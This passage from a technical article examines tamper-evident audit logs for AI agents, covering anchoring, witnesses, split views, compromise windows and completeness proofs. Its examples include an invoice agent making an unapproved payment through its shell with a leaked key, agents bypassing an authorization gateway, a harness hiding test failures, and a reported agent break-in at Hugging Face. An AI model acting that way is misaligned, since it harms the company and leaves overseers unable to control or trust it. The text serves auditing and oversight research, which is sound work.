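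To anchor the capsule, a registrar puts the same 32 bytes in the payload of a second statement, which has a complete SCITT header. The service returns a receipt for this statement. A verifier has to recompute the capsule's identifier, check each envelope, confirm that the registered statement contains the same identifier, and check the receipt with a key it trusts. It may report the capsule as "anchored" only if the statement and the receipt pass.

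The service therefore receives only a hash, and the operator can register old capsules later without changing them. But a receipt for the second statement doesn't prove that the key in the envelope belonged to the operator. The verifier has to check that separately, for example against a list of approved keys.

Similarly, a valid signature doesn't make an agent's record registrable in Toraman's format, and Toraman forbids verifiers to assume that it does. A record qualifies only if its signed header includes the issuer and the subject, with the chain's name as the subject. Toraman acknowledges that the draft's reference implementation doesn't yet add these fields, so a transparency service that follows the RFC could refuse that implementation's records.

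### Every entry or only batch roots

The table compares the two approaches for a log of 10,000 entries, with 100 entries per batch. The middle column applies to a custodian like Emirdag's, which keeps the records it registers.

| | Every entry | Batch roots |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 100 |
| What the service can check | Signature, link and number of each entry | Signature on each statement; continuity of the roots |
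| Evidence for one entry | The entry's receipt | The batch's receipt and a Merkle proof of seven hashes |
| What the service learns | Time and number of each action | Time and size of each batch |
| Entries still open to rewriting | Those awaiting registration | The open batch and those in the queue |
| If the operator loses its log | The custodian has the records | Only the roots remain |

Registering entries separately gives an outside party a chance to notice a broken chain within minutes, and it preserves records that the operator might later lose or withhold. But the service must be able to handle every agent's traffic, and its customers must trust it with details of their business. Emirdag concedes that someone with access to only the record headers could infer when and how often an agent acts.

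Batch roots suit an agent that makes thousands of routine calls or often works offline. The service can't verify that the 100 entries under a root form a valid chain, or even that they exist. An auditor can verify this only after receiving the entries.

An operator can combine the two approaches by registering payments and other consequential actions individually and batching the rest. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registration for consequential records. They also assign signing and submission to an auditing service separate from the agent. Registering the invoice agent's payment entry before it calls the bank would add one network exchange, but the agent has to be online then anyway.

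### The full check, offline

Suppose the supplier hires an auditor to check entry 4. She works on a computer with no network connection and doesn't trust Example Ltd. She needs the following materials:

| Material | Where she gets it |
|---|---|
| Entry 4 and its signature | Example Ltd |
| Full payment request, if she needs to read it | Example Ltd |
| Merkle proof: position 4, batch size 8, three hashes | Example Ltd |
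| Signed statement for batch 0 | Example Ltd or the transparency service |
| Receipt for that statement | Example Ltd or the transparency service |
| Public keys of the agent instance and of Example Ltd | A source independent of the log, such as a contract |
| Public key of the transparency service | The service, through a separate channel |
| Rules for the canonical form and both trees | Published specifications |
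| Verification software | Her own copy |

With these she can carry out the whole check:

1. Hash the payment request and compare the result with the hash in entry 4. Skip this step if she has only the entry.
2. Put entry 4 into canonical form, hash it and verify the agent instance's signature.
3. Compute M(0) from entry 4 and the three hashes in the Merkle proof, and compare it with the batch root in the statement.
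4. Compute R(0) from M(0) and the previous root, here 32 zero bytes, and compare it with the chained root in the statement.
5. Confirm that the statement names invoice-agent-0381 and a range that includes entry 4, and verify Example Ltd's signature on it.
6. Remove any receipt attached to the statement, because the service registered the statement without one.
7. Apply the inclusion proof in the receipt to the statement to compute the root of the service's tree.
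8. Verify the service's signature on that root, and read the registration time if the signature covers one.

RFC 9943 allows a relying party to check only the receipt, since the service has already checked the issuer's signature. In a dispute, the auditor should check both, so that she doesn't depend on the service's check.

If every step succeeds, entry 4 existed in exactly this form by the registration time, and Example Ltd had committed to it as part of this agent's log. If the auditor has all eight entries, she can instead rebuild the whole tree and also verify the chain from entry 0 to h7.

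If M(0) doesn't match, someone may have changed the entry, or Example Ltd may have sent the wrong proof. If the receipt fails, the auditor lacks an anchor, but the log may still be intact. Toraman makes the same distinction for checkpoints. If a checkpoint is missing or unusable, the auditor can't tell whether the end of the log is missing, but this is not evidence against the entries. It is normal for a log to continue past its last anchor, provided the anchored head appears at the right position.

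An offline check can't reveal whether someone has revoked a key since the auditor obtained it, and it can't rule out a split view. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that, once a service has issued a receipt, no auditor with read access can see an inconsistent history. Toraman is more cautious, which is justified for an auditor working offline, because a receipt proves only that the statement was in one version of the service's log. Ruling out a second version requires consistency proofs and people who monitor the log.

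The auditor also depends on Example Ltd for most of her materials. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that anchoring guarantees only that a commitment exists, so the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the entries and proofs and who must disclose them. If the company withholds entry 4, the statement and receipt show only that it committed to a batch of eight entries.

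## Where and how often should a chain be anchored?

Example Ltd has to decide who will hold its anchors and how often to send them. The holder could be a timestamp authority, a public log, a custodian, a blockchain, or a simple witness that stores a few bytes. Another server inside the company would not be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

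### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time, usually using the RFC 3161 protocol from 2001. The recorder sends R(0) and normally gets a signed token back within a second or two. Some authorities charge a small fee, and others are free. An auditor can check the token offline with the authority's public key, but has to trust that the authority's clock is accurate and that it controls its signing key. Anyone who stole that key could issue tokens for any past date.

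Even an honest timestamping authority can't stop a company from getting two versions of the same batch timestamped, because it signs whatever hash it receives and the protocol doesn't require it to publish a list of them. On 14 September, Example Ltd could obtain tokens for two versions of batch 0, one with a payment of 4,900 euros and one with 490, and later present whichever it needs. Both tokens would be genuine, but they would prove only that each version existed by that day, not that it was the only one.

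### Sigstore's Rekor

A transparency log publishes a list of its entries. Rekor, run by the open-source project Sigstore, is a public log that developers use mainly for software signatures. Sigstore had planned to make version 2 of Rekor the default, but now says that its public service will stay on version 1 "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 and the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography both require changes in client software, and the project doesn't want to disrupt users before it has to. Version 2 runs in production for anyone who opts in.

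Rekor version 1 returns a signed timestamp with its proof, but according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 requires the client to get one from a separate timestamp authority. Version 2 also dropped the entry type for COSE, the signature format that SCITT statements use. Example Ltd could still register a signed hash of its statement, but Rekor's proof would not be a standard SCITT receipt.

A reply from version 2 takes a few seconds because the log handles requests in batches. The recorder has to keep the returned proof because version 2 has no lookup by hash or position. The public service is free and has an availability target of 99.5%, which allows nearly two days of downtime a year. Its address changes about every six months according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, but yearly according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. Sigstore freezes each old instance soon after opening the next, so a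 recorder that kept using the same address would eventually stop getting anchors.

Rekor doesn't check batch numbers, so it would accept both versions of batch 0. But both would be public, and an auditor who searched for everything signed with Example Ltd's key would find both. The company could evade the search by signing one version with a different key, unless its contract with the supplier specifies the only valid key.

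### Custodians and simple witnesses

A private custodian, like the one in Emirdag's design, can hold the entries as well as the hashes. Registration takes one network exchange. The operator pays for a contract and storage, and outsiders have to trust that the custodian wouldn't replace a record to please the operator. If the custodian goes out of business, the evidence it holds may disappear.

The simplest anchor records only the number of entries and the hash of the latest one. A witness in *halo-record*, an open-source recorder by Brian Kuan, stores just these two values, which for the invoice log are 8 and h7. Anyone can run a witness at almost no cost, but one run by Example Ltd proves nothing to the supplier. Kuan intends to fund his work with a hosted service, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. A commenter on *Show HN*, the post in which brian_kuan presented the package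 on the forum Hacker News, objected that "no big name is hosting a witness".

Another commenter asked why the holder of a chain couldn't change an entry and "re-seal" it. The holder can, because the hashes in *halo-record* involve no secret. The log therefore needs the witness for integrity too, although the documentation presents it as a means of proving completeness. The witness can't show that the recorder logged every action.

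The supplier could act as a witness itself. If Example Ltd sends it a signed message containing 8 and h7 just after the payment, the supplier can later show any third party what the company committed to. But this alone doesn't stop the company from sending its auditor a different head.

### Blockchains

A public blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers store and extend under common rules, so no single company can rewrite it. Example Ltd could store R(0) directly on Ethereum, using a small program called a contract, or write it to a cheaper layer-2 chain, which bundles transactions and records them on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that many layer-2 chains rely on a single sequencer, the machine that orders transactions. If the sequencer fails or rejects an anchor, the user can submit the transaction through Ethereum instead.

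OpenTimestamps combines many people's hashes in a Merkle tree and puts only the root on the Bitcoin blockchain. Its public servers are free, but a complete proof often takes hours. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), an Internet-Draft at version 06, proposes using these proofs with SCITT. An auditor can check a proof against independently validated Bitcoin data without contacting the anchoring service. Like a timestamp token, the proof doesn't show whether Example Ltd also anchored another version.

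The order of anchors on a blockchain isn't reliable evidence of the order of events. Brömme warns that when several agents submit at once, their anchors' order may reflect fees and network delays.

| Holder | What outsiders have to trust | Delay | Cost | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Its clock and key | Seconds | Free or a small fee | Stolen key; tokens for two versions |
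| Rekor version 2 with a timestamp authority | The log operator, its witnesses and the authority | A few seconds | Free | Outage; split view; lost proof |
| Private custodian | One company | One network exchange | Contract and storage | Collusion; insolvency |
| Ethereum or a layer-2 chain | The chain's rules and, at first, any sequencer | Seconds to minutes | A fee per anchor | Congestion; dispute over which contract counts |
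| OpenTimestamps | Bitcoin | Often hours | Free | Slow proofs; proofs for two versions |
| Simple witness | Its honesty and its storage | One network exchange | Almost nothing | Lost file; nobody knows the witness |

### Split views and countersignatures

A transparency service can itself cheat by showing the supplier and the auditor logs with different statements for batch 0 and giving each of them a valid receipt. Witnesses make this split view harder to create by checking the log's growth, whereas the witness in *halo-record* only stores numbers.

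A witness stores the last log root it signed. When the service presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof is correct. The service can attach these countersignatures to its receipts, so an auditor can check them offline. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses don't examine what the log contains, so they would still countersign if Example Ltd registered two versions of batch 0 in the same log.

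The auditor decides in advance which witnesses she accepts and how many of them must sign. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* calls these choices, together with the log's public key, a trust policy. If the policy lists n witnesses and requires k signatures, two conflicting states of the log need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n of the witnesses must sign both. An honest witness won't do this, because no valid proof connects the two states. A dishonest service therefore needs at least 2k − n dishonest or hacked witnesses to get both states signed.

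| Rule | Witnesses that must sign both states | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 11 of 15 | 7 | 4 |

A "2 of 4" rule gives no protection, since the service can show each state to a different honest pair. A bare majority of 15 fails if a single witness is dishonest. In a 2023 message to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log, Niels Möller worked out how large k must be in a k-of-n rule for any k honest witnesses to rule out a split view. Up to n − k witnesses may then be dishonest, and that number must be smaller than 2k − n, the minimum overlap between two groups of k witnesses, so k must exceed two thirds of n. With fewer than four witnesses, all of them have to sign, so one outage stops the log from getting enough signatures.

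The calculation applies only if both readers use the same list of witnesses. If the supplier trusts witnesses A to D and the auditor trusts E to H, the service can show each group of witnesses a different log without corrupting any of them.

It also assumes that the witnesses fail independently. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* considers the case where a government orders several required witnesses to comply, and proposes a blockchain as the witness instead. A log operator can combine the two approaches, since metamorphic_log's *MetamorphicLog.Anchor* defines a format for anchoring a log's signed root in a blockchain, another log or a timestamp token.

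Witness networks are still at an early stage. Rekor 2.0.1 enabled witnessing, according to a November 2025 release note in Sigstore's *Releases*. IPng operates witnesses, and its page *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness in service and a production witness under construction.

### The Agent Record

*The Agent Record* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft at the IETF, uses witnesses to check the histories of AI agents. A registry keeps a hash-chained log for each agent and regularly signs a Merkle root, called a checkpoint. The reference deployment does this every five minutes. Witnesses check each checkpoint against the last one they saw and publish their countersignatures where the registry can't write. Example Ltd could register h7 with the registry as a "seal", the draft's term for a hash of content stored elsewhere.

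The draft, now at version 01, has unusually specific rules because reviewers broke the reference software. For example, a verifier may not count a countersignature from a witness that has no earlier checkpoint to compare, either because the witness is new or because someone deleted its stored data or renamed the log. Such a countersignature shows only that the registry signed this root, which would also be true of a rewritten log. A verifier also may not count a witness's refusal as support, even though the refusal repeats the same root and looks much like a countersignature.

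A verifier has to report one of four results:

- "witnessed" if every proof is valid and a witness chosen by the verifier's user has confirmed continuity
- "consistent-unwitnessed" if the proofs are valid under a registry key from another source, but no such countersignature exists
- "unanchored" if every key came from the file under examination
- "diverged" if a proof fails, a witness refused the checkpoint, or two versions conflict

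The third result exists because two reviewers each found a place where the software checked a signature with a key from the same file, so a forger could have supplied both the signature and the key. The project's own audit then found that its proof checker accepted forged proofs for logs of more than about 4.3 billion entries, because one of the calculations cuts numbers to 32 bits in some programming languages.

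*The Agent Record* claims that a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes. This is too strong for a single reader, who can get the result "witnessed" from one countersignature. Suppose the supplier relies on witness A and the auditor on witness B. The registry can show each witness a different log from the start, and once each witness has confirmed a second checkpoint, both readers see "witnessed". They would discover the conflict only by comparing checkpoints or reading the countersignatures that the other witness published.

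According to the draft, a registry is in production for a community of more than 600 AI agents. The design will be called version 0.1 only after an independent developer rebuilds the verifier from the specification, which none has done yet.

### Calculating the compromise window

Entries remain open to rewriting until an outside party has registered an anchor that covers them. If N is the number of entries in a batch, Δ the mean interval between entries and D the delay between closing a batch and registering its root, the compromise window W is:

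W = N × Δ + D

After one batch closes, the next takes N × Δ on average to collect its N entries. The outside party then takes a further D to receive and register its root.

Earlier entries in a batch are exposed for longer. The last entry is exposed only for D, and the first for about (N − 1) × Δ + D. In the invoice log, the recorder wrote entry 4 at 09:31:07 and closed the batch at 09:34:20. If the receipt arrived at 09:35, someone with the keys had just under four minutes to change the amount.

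Bindschaedler and colleagues use N × Δ alone, which is reasonable if anchoring takes a second or two. With OpenTimestamps, the delay D usually matters more than the batch size. If a proof takes an hour and the agent writes one entry per second, reducing the batch from 100 entries to 10 only shortens the window from 3,700 seconds to 3,610.

The mean interval is also a poor guide because agents work in bursts. Help Net Security quotes Kuan as saying that the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. At that average rate, one action every 25 seconds, a batch of 100 would take about 41 minutes to fill. But if the agent made 99 calls in a minute and then waited overnight for an answer, those 99 entries would stay exposed until morning. A recorder should therefore close a batch after a fixed number of entries or a fixed time, whichever comes first.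 With a five-minute limit, W can't exceed five minutes plus D, as long as the connection works.

The same calculation applies to *The Agent Record*. An event may wait almost five minutes for a checkpoint. If the witnesses also run every five minutes, it may wait almost five more for a countersignature.

Operators can anchor consequential entries sooner than the rest. Brömme would anchor approvals, privilege changes, data transfers and external tool calls immediately, but offers no measurements.

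### The Agent Flight Recorder experiments

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines. They generated artificial logs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls in eight categories, with about 15% of calls running in parallel, and processed them on one Apple computer. They ran five configurations, each adding a layer to the one before. The timings below come from 30 runs with 10,000 entries each.

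| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Schema | Structured fields in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Chain | SHA-256 hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | A Merkle tree for every 100 entries | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | Signed blockchain anchors | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

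Compared with plain logging, the full system adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry. The paper says it adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the system's totals. The median time also doesn't reflect the work at the end of each batch, because only one entry in 100 triggers it. Building the tree and signing the anchor takes about 30 milliseconds, or roughly 0.3 milliseconds per entry when spread over the batch, which is still negligible next to a model call. The figures exclude the time an anchor spends on the network.

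The researchers also replayed 38 real events from five runs of the coding agent SWE-agent on software repair tasks. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4. The sample is small and contains no approvals or delegations, the events most likely to matter in a dispute.

#### Cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of anchoring by sending 100 transactions to Base Sepolia, the test network of a layer-2 chain. Each transaction used about 91,800 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. They then projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries, assuming one entry per second and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay for gas.

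| Entries per batch | Window without submission delay | Anchors | Ethereum | Layer-2 chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the amount of gas used, but the 3,000-fold difference between the two chains comes from their assumed gas prices of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the layer-2 chain. Their projection also leaves out the separate fee that layer-2 chains usually charge for posting data to Ethereum. Actual costs will vary, but batches of 100 on a layer-2 chain would probably still be affordable for most companies.

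Windows of less than a minute are practical on a layer-2 chain only if the auditor is willing to rely on the sequencer. The chain may accept an anchor within seconds, but the transaction takes at least several minutes to become final on Ethereum, and until then the sequencer could drop or reorder it. Brömme counts an anchor from the moment of finality on chains that have it. By that standard, even a batch of 10 has a window of minutes.

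#### Detection

The tampering tests mentioned earlier, on a log of 10,000 entries, gave these detection rates for each configuration:

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms, but the results imply that the simulated attacker changed entries without recomputing the hashes after them. An attacker who recomputed them would have evaded the Chain configuration every time, not only when changing the final entry. The paper's threat model includes such an attacker, who could also have rebuilt the Merkle trees, because the Merkle configuration keeps the roots on the machine. Only the outside anchor in the Full configuration would have revealed the change, and only if the anchor predated the attack.

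The fork result supports anchoring more directly, because only comparison with the anchored roots revealed the forks. But storing those roots with any outside party would have worked as well as using a blockchain.

#### Searching the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues also planted failures in three invented incidents and tried to find them. In one, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. For a question about delegation, the text search returned 13 entries, also with only one relevant, and couldn't reconstruct the chain of causes. These results are a good argument for structured entries, but not for cryptography, since a structured log without hashes would allow the same field searches. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their format only with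 plain text search.

#### Whether a blockchain removes the need for agreement

Bindschaedler and colleagues' main argument for a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute need not agree in advance on whom to trust. They consider a timestamp authority or a transparency log cheaper, but limited to people who have accepted it. Their prototype has only one kind of anchor, so the experiments don't test this comparison, which they leave to future work.

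The blockchain procedure also requires some agreement in advance, because an auditor has to know which contract holds the anchors and which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. The operator publishes both separately, for example in a signed document. If Example Ltd anchored a different version of batch 0 from each of two accounts, it could wait until the supplier complained and then name whichever account suited it. The rule that the earlier anchor counts would not prevent this, because it applies only within one account. The supplier therefore needs the contract address and account before the dispute begins, just as it would need the name of a timestamp authority or the key of a transparency service. A blockchain does remove the need to trust one company to preserve the anchors.

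For a supplier and a customer who already have a contract, a public log with witnesses or two timestamp authorities would usually be simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties to a future dispute don't know each other or can't agree on any institution to trust.

### When the operator waits on purpose

The formula for the window holds only if the recorder submits each batch promptly. Suppose Example Ltd has still not registered batch 0 when the supplier complains at 11:00. The company can change entry 4, rebuild the chain and register the new root at 11:30, and an auditor's cryptographic checks will all succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this strategic delay as a limitation. Outside monitoring of the anchors can reduce it.

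The statement for batch 0 gives a closing time of 09:34:20, but its registration time is 11:30. To judge that delay, the auditor has to know what was normal. A contract could require an anchor every 15 minutes, even if the agent has written nothing new, because otherwise a missing anchor might only mean that the agent was idle. brian_kuan argues that a customer who expects regular checkpoints will notice when one is missing. This works only if someone watches for them, and a failed connection can cause the same gap. The late anchor shows that the entries could have been rewritten for about two hours, but it doesn't show that anyone rewrote them.

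Example Ltd could also keep to the schedule by registering empty batches while it holds back the real entries. The payment would then appear in a batch registered two hours after the time in entry 4. If the company changed that time, the new time would conflict with the bank's record of the request.

Anchoring the payment entry before the harness contacts the bank gives better protection. Most reasons to rewrite a log arise only after something has gone wrong, and by then the company has committed to the payee and amount. If the harness waits for the receipt before it sends the request, holding back the anchor also holds back the payment. The wait would be a few seconds with Rekor but possibly hours with OpenTimestamps, which makes OpenTimestamps unsuitable here. Example Ltd controls the harness and could switch the rule off, but an auditor could then compare the bank's record with entry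 4's registration time and see that the bank received the request first.

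## How can an auditor know that nothing was left out?

Suppose that at 09:33 on 14 September, two minutes after the payment in entry 4, the invoice agent sends another 2,300 euros to an account that nobody approved. It makes the payment by running a script in its command shell, using a bank key that an employee had left in a configuration file. Example Ltd's recorder doesn't cover the shell, so it writes no entry for this payment.

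The supplier's auditor could repeat her whole offline check and find nothing wrong. The recorder assigns sequence numbers as it writes, so an event that never reaches it leaves no gap. The head h7 and the roots M(0) and R(0) are the same as if the second payment had never been made, and the company's signature and the transparency service's receipt are both valid. An anchor exposes changes to recorded entries, but leaving out the payment required no such change. The auditor would learn of the second payment only from the bank, whose statement for that day lists both payments.

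### Two histories with the same log

The proof in Zhao that a log alone can't settle such questions uses a small model. The audited party, which includes the agent and its operator's staff, keeps its own log and can sign it. It may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, are outside the party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A rule takes some of those records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

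Take the claim that every payment the invoice agent made on 14 September had a grant from the authorization server. In one world, the agent made only the payment in entry 4. In another, it also paid the 2,300 euros without a grant. The log is identical in both, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves a sound rule only "undecidable". This is Zhao's lemma, and three corollaries follow from it:

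- **Coverage.** If every world could gain an unauthorized payment without any change to the independent records that a sound rule reads, the rule can never return "supported".
- **Authorization.** If only the audited party recorded an approval, or the independent record of it lacks the payee or the amount, there is another world with the same records in which nobody approved that payment.
- **Integrity.** An omitted payment changes neither the signed entries nor an outside checkpoint of them, so under the coverage condition no signature, hash chain or anchor can justify "supported".

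The result holds only under the coverage condition. The proof does not apply if the auditor also reads the bank's complete record of the account, because an extra payment would change that record.

Refuting the claim that an agent made only authorized payments takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the bank's record shows that the agent made a payment, and the authorization server's complete log has no grant for it, the claim is false, regardless of how many other payments were authorized or how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs a grant for each payment that occurred, and evidence that would have shown any unauthorized payment.

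The corollaries don't depend on the unrealistic assumption that the audited party never invents actions. Allowing invented entries only adds possible worlds, so the pairs of worlds used in the proofs still exist. But a refutation does depend on the assumption if it uses the agent's own entry to show who acted, because an intruder could have planted that entry.

Zhao's model is also stricter than a financial audit, since it leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). An auditor who traced 60 randomly chosen bank payments to the log and found an entry for each would have good evidence that few were missing, but in Zhao's model the claim that none were missing would still be undecidable.

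### Is the independent writer accurate?

In Zhao's email case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao makes this checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March. Each had to meet version 3 of the firm's policy, which requires a person to first approve a grant for the email. The evidence is the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

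| Evidence | Finding | Verdict on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration | The agent can email any domain, and an approval step exists | Undecidable |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree | This email met the policy | Open until the auditor has matched every other delivery |
| Email tx-23: a confirmation in the chat interface, but no grant in a complete server log | This email violated the policy | Contradicted |
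| Email tx-31: the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | No effect |
| Four deliveries at the gateway, but three entries in the agent's log | Undecidable for the fourth email, because other people may use the same account | No effect |

The records are invented, and Zhao hasn't tried the method on real ones. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether a firm can find independent writers as accurate as those assumed in the model.

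The verdict on tx-23 requires the authorization server's log to be complete, but in the same case a storage migration destroyed an hour of that log. If the migration had also silently lost the grant for tx-23, the auditor would have accused the firm of a violation that never happened. She can't prove the server's log complete from that log alone, just as she couldn't with the agent's log. Zhao's model avoids this regress by assuming accuracy. An auditor eventually has to trust some log without checking it against another, preferably one kept by a party with its own reasons to keep good records. A bank is a better choice than most, because its accounts have to balance and its customers complain about errors.

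Whether the logs count as independent also depends on who the auditor is. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server. This may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but for an outsider in a dispute with the firm, all three logs come from one interested party. The gateway log may also not cover every route, since an agent with a web browser could send the file through a webmail service and bypass the firm's mail gateway. Zhao lists this as a limit that remains even when all the records are present, because no log can show that an action didn't bypass every recorded path.

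### The Hearsay experiments

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of log on working software. It ran 14 programming tasks on five coding-agent harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Eight of the tasks recreate failures from production systems, and six come from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each used for 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

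In the comparison that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues gave aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified every time, while checks against a ledger outside the harness detected every falsehood. The researchers call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false.

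#### How the outside ledger works

A harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers put a recorder at both points. One is a proxy that logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs the processes that start, their exit codes (which show whether a program reported success) and the files that change. Both recorders write to a ledger that the harness can't write to. Each row contains the hash of the previous one, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

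Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or alteration. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split it into comparable pieces, plus a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

The researchers also removed, changed or added one piece in copies of genuine records, then checked each record without looking at its original.

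| Test | Omissions found | All alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged as containing additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified aider runs | 14 of 14 | 28 of 28 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek runs, five formats | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three formats | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The DeepSeek result of one false alarm is too favourable, because the researchers extended the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had set beforehand, the check flagged 37 clean records. The GPT-5.5 result is more convincing, because the researchers set every rule before the first run. In later runs of cline and opencode under the same rules, the check detected 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms.

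#### Gaps that nobody planned

The comparison also found omissions the researchers hadn't introduced. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If a reply contains several, the harness rejects it and requests just one, but its record shows neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, but the omission check flagged only 15. Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators also found some transcripts unreliable in places and some activity missing from their data.

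Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal such gaps. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each aider record was a faithful account. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. The second called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records. Their answers were therefore no use for finding omissions. In a separate test with all three kinds of alteration, human readers, judged by majority vote, noticed 37% of the altered records.

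The researchers also searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. They used language models to make these judgements, but a model from a second company gave the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and also found no such record.

#### Testing the second writer

Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against a third record, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. To pass this check, an operator who rewrote the ledger would have had to change the provider's copies too. The check is a practical way to test the accuracy that Zhao assumes, if the provider keeps such copies and will release them.

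A ledger can accurately record false information. In another 14 runs, the researchers had a harness change the output of failed software tests to a pass before the model saw it. The proxy correctly logged the false text, because that was what the harness sent. Only the exit codes from the second recorder revealed the failures, and they did so in all 11 runs where a test failed.

The ledger also relied on a closed sandbox. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only route to the network, and no other connection succeeded. An invoice agent also needs a route to its bank, which a second writer would have to cover. The runs were all short coding tasks under one operator, so error rates could be quite different for agents that work for weeks with many outside services.

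### A gateway that every action must pass

If the invoice agent could reach the bank only through a separate gateway like the one in *aiAuthZ*, the gateway would log a second payment even if the agent's own recorder failed.

The condition is hard to meet. In tests with two agent runtimes that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. *aiAuthZ* offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

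1. A program scans the runtime's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools duplicate those behind the gateway.
2. The operator places the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.
3. The gateway keeps all passwords and keys. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway inserts them only into calls it has allowed.

The third would have stopped the 2,300-euro payment if Example Ltd had moved every copy of its bank key to the gateway. It doesn't help with a copy that an employee forgot, or with services that need no key. In the experiments, the gateway denied every dangerous call that 15 language models attempted in eight attack scenarios. But the experiments sent those calls to the gateway's policy engine, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would find a way around the gateway.

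A gateway's log may also differ from what happened. By default, *aiAuthZ* only returns "allow" or "deny", and the agent's runtime makes the call. A compromised runtime could request permission to pay Northside Paper and then pay someone else. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself, so its log describes the request that was sent. This mode is better for payments, although the bank may still reject the request.

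If Example Ltd runs the gateway, outsiders also have to trust the company not to omit rows. Logs from a gateway run by the bank or another outside party would be stronger evidence, but that party would see more of the company's business.

### Comparing the log with outside records

Financial auditors test completeness by starting from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and looking for each item in the company's books. They test occurrence by going from the books to the outside source. An auditor can also reconcile an agent's log with outside records in both directions.

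| Bank's record | Agent's log | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
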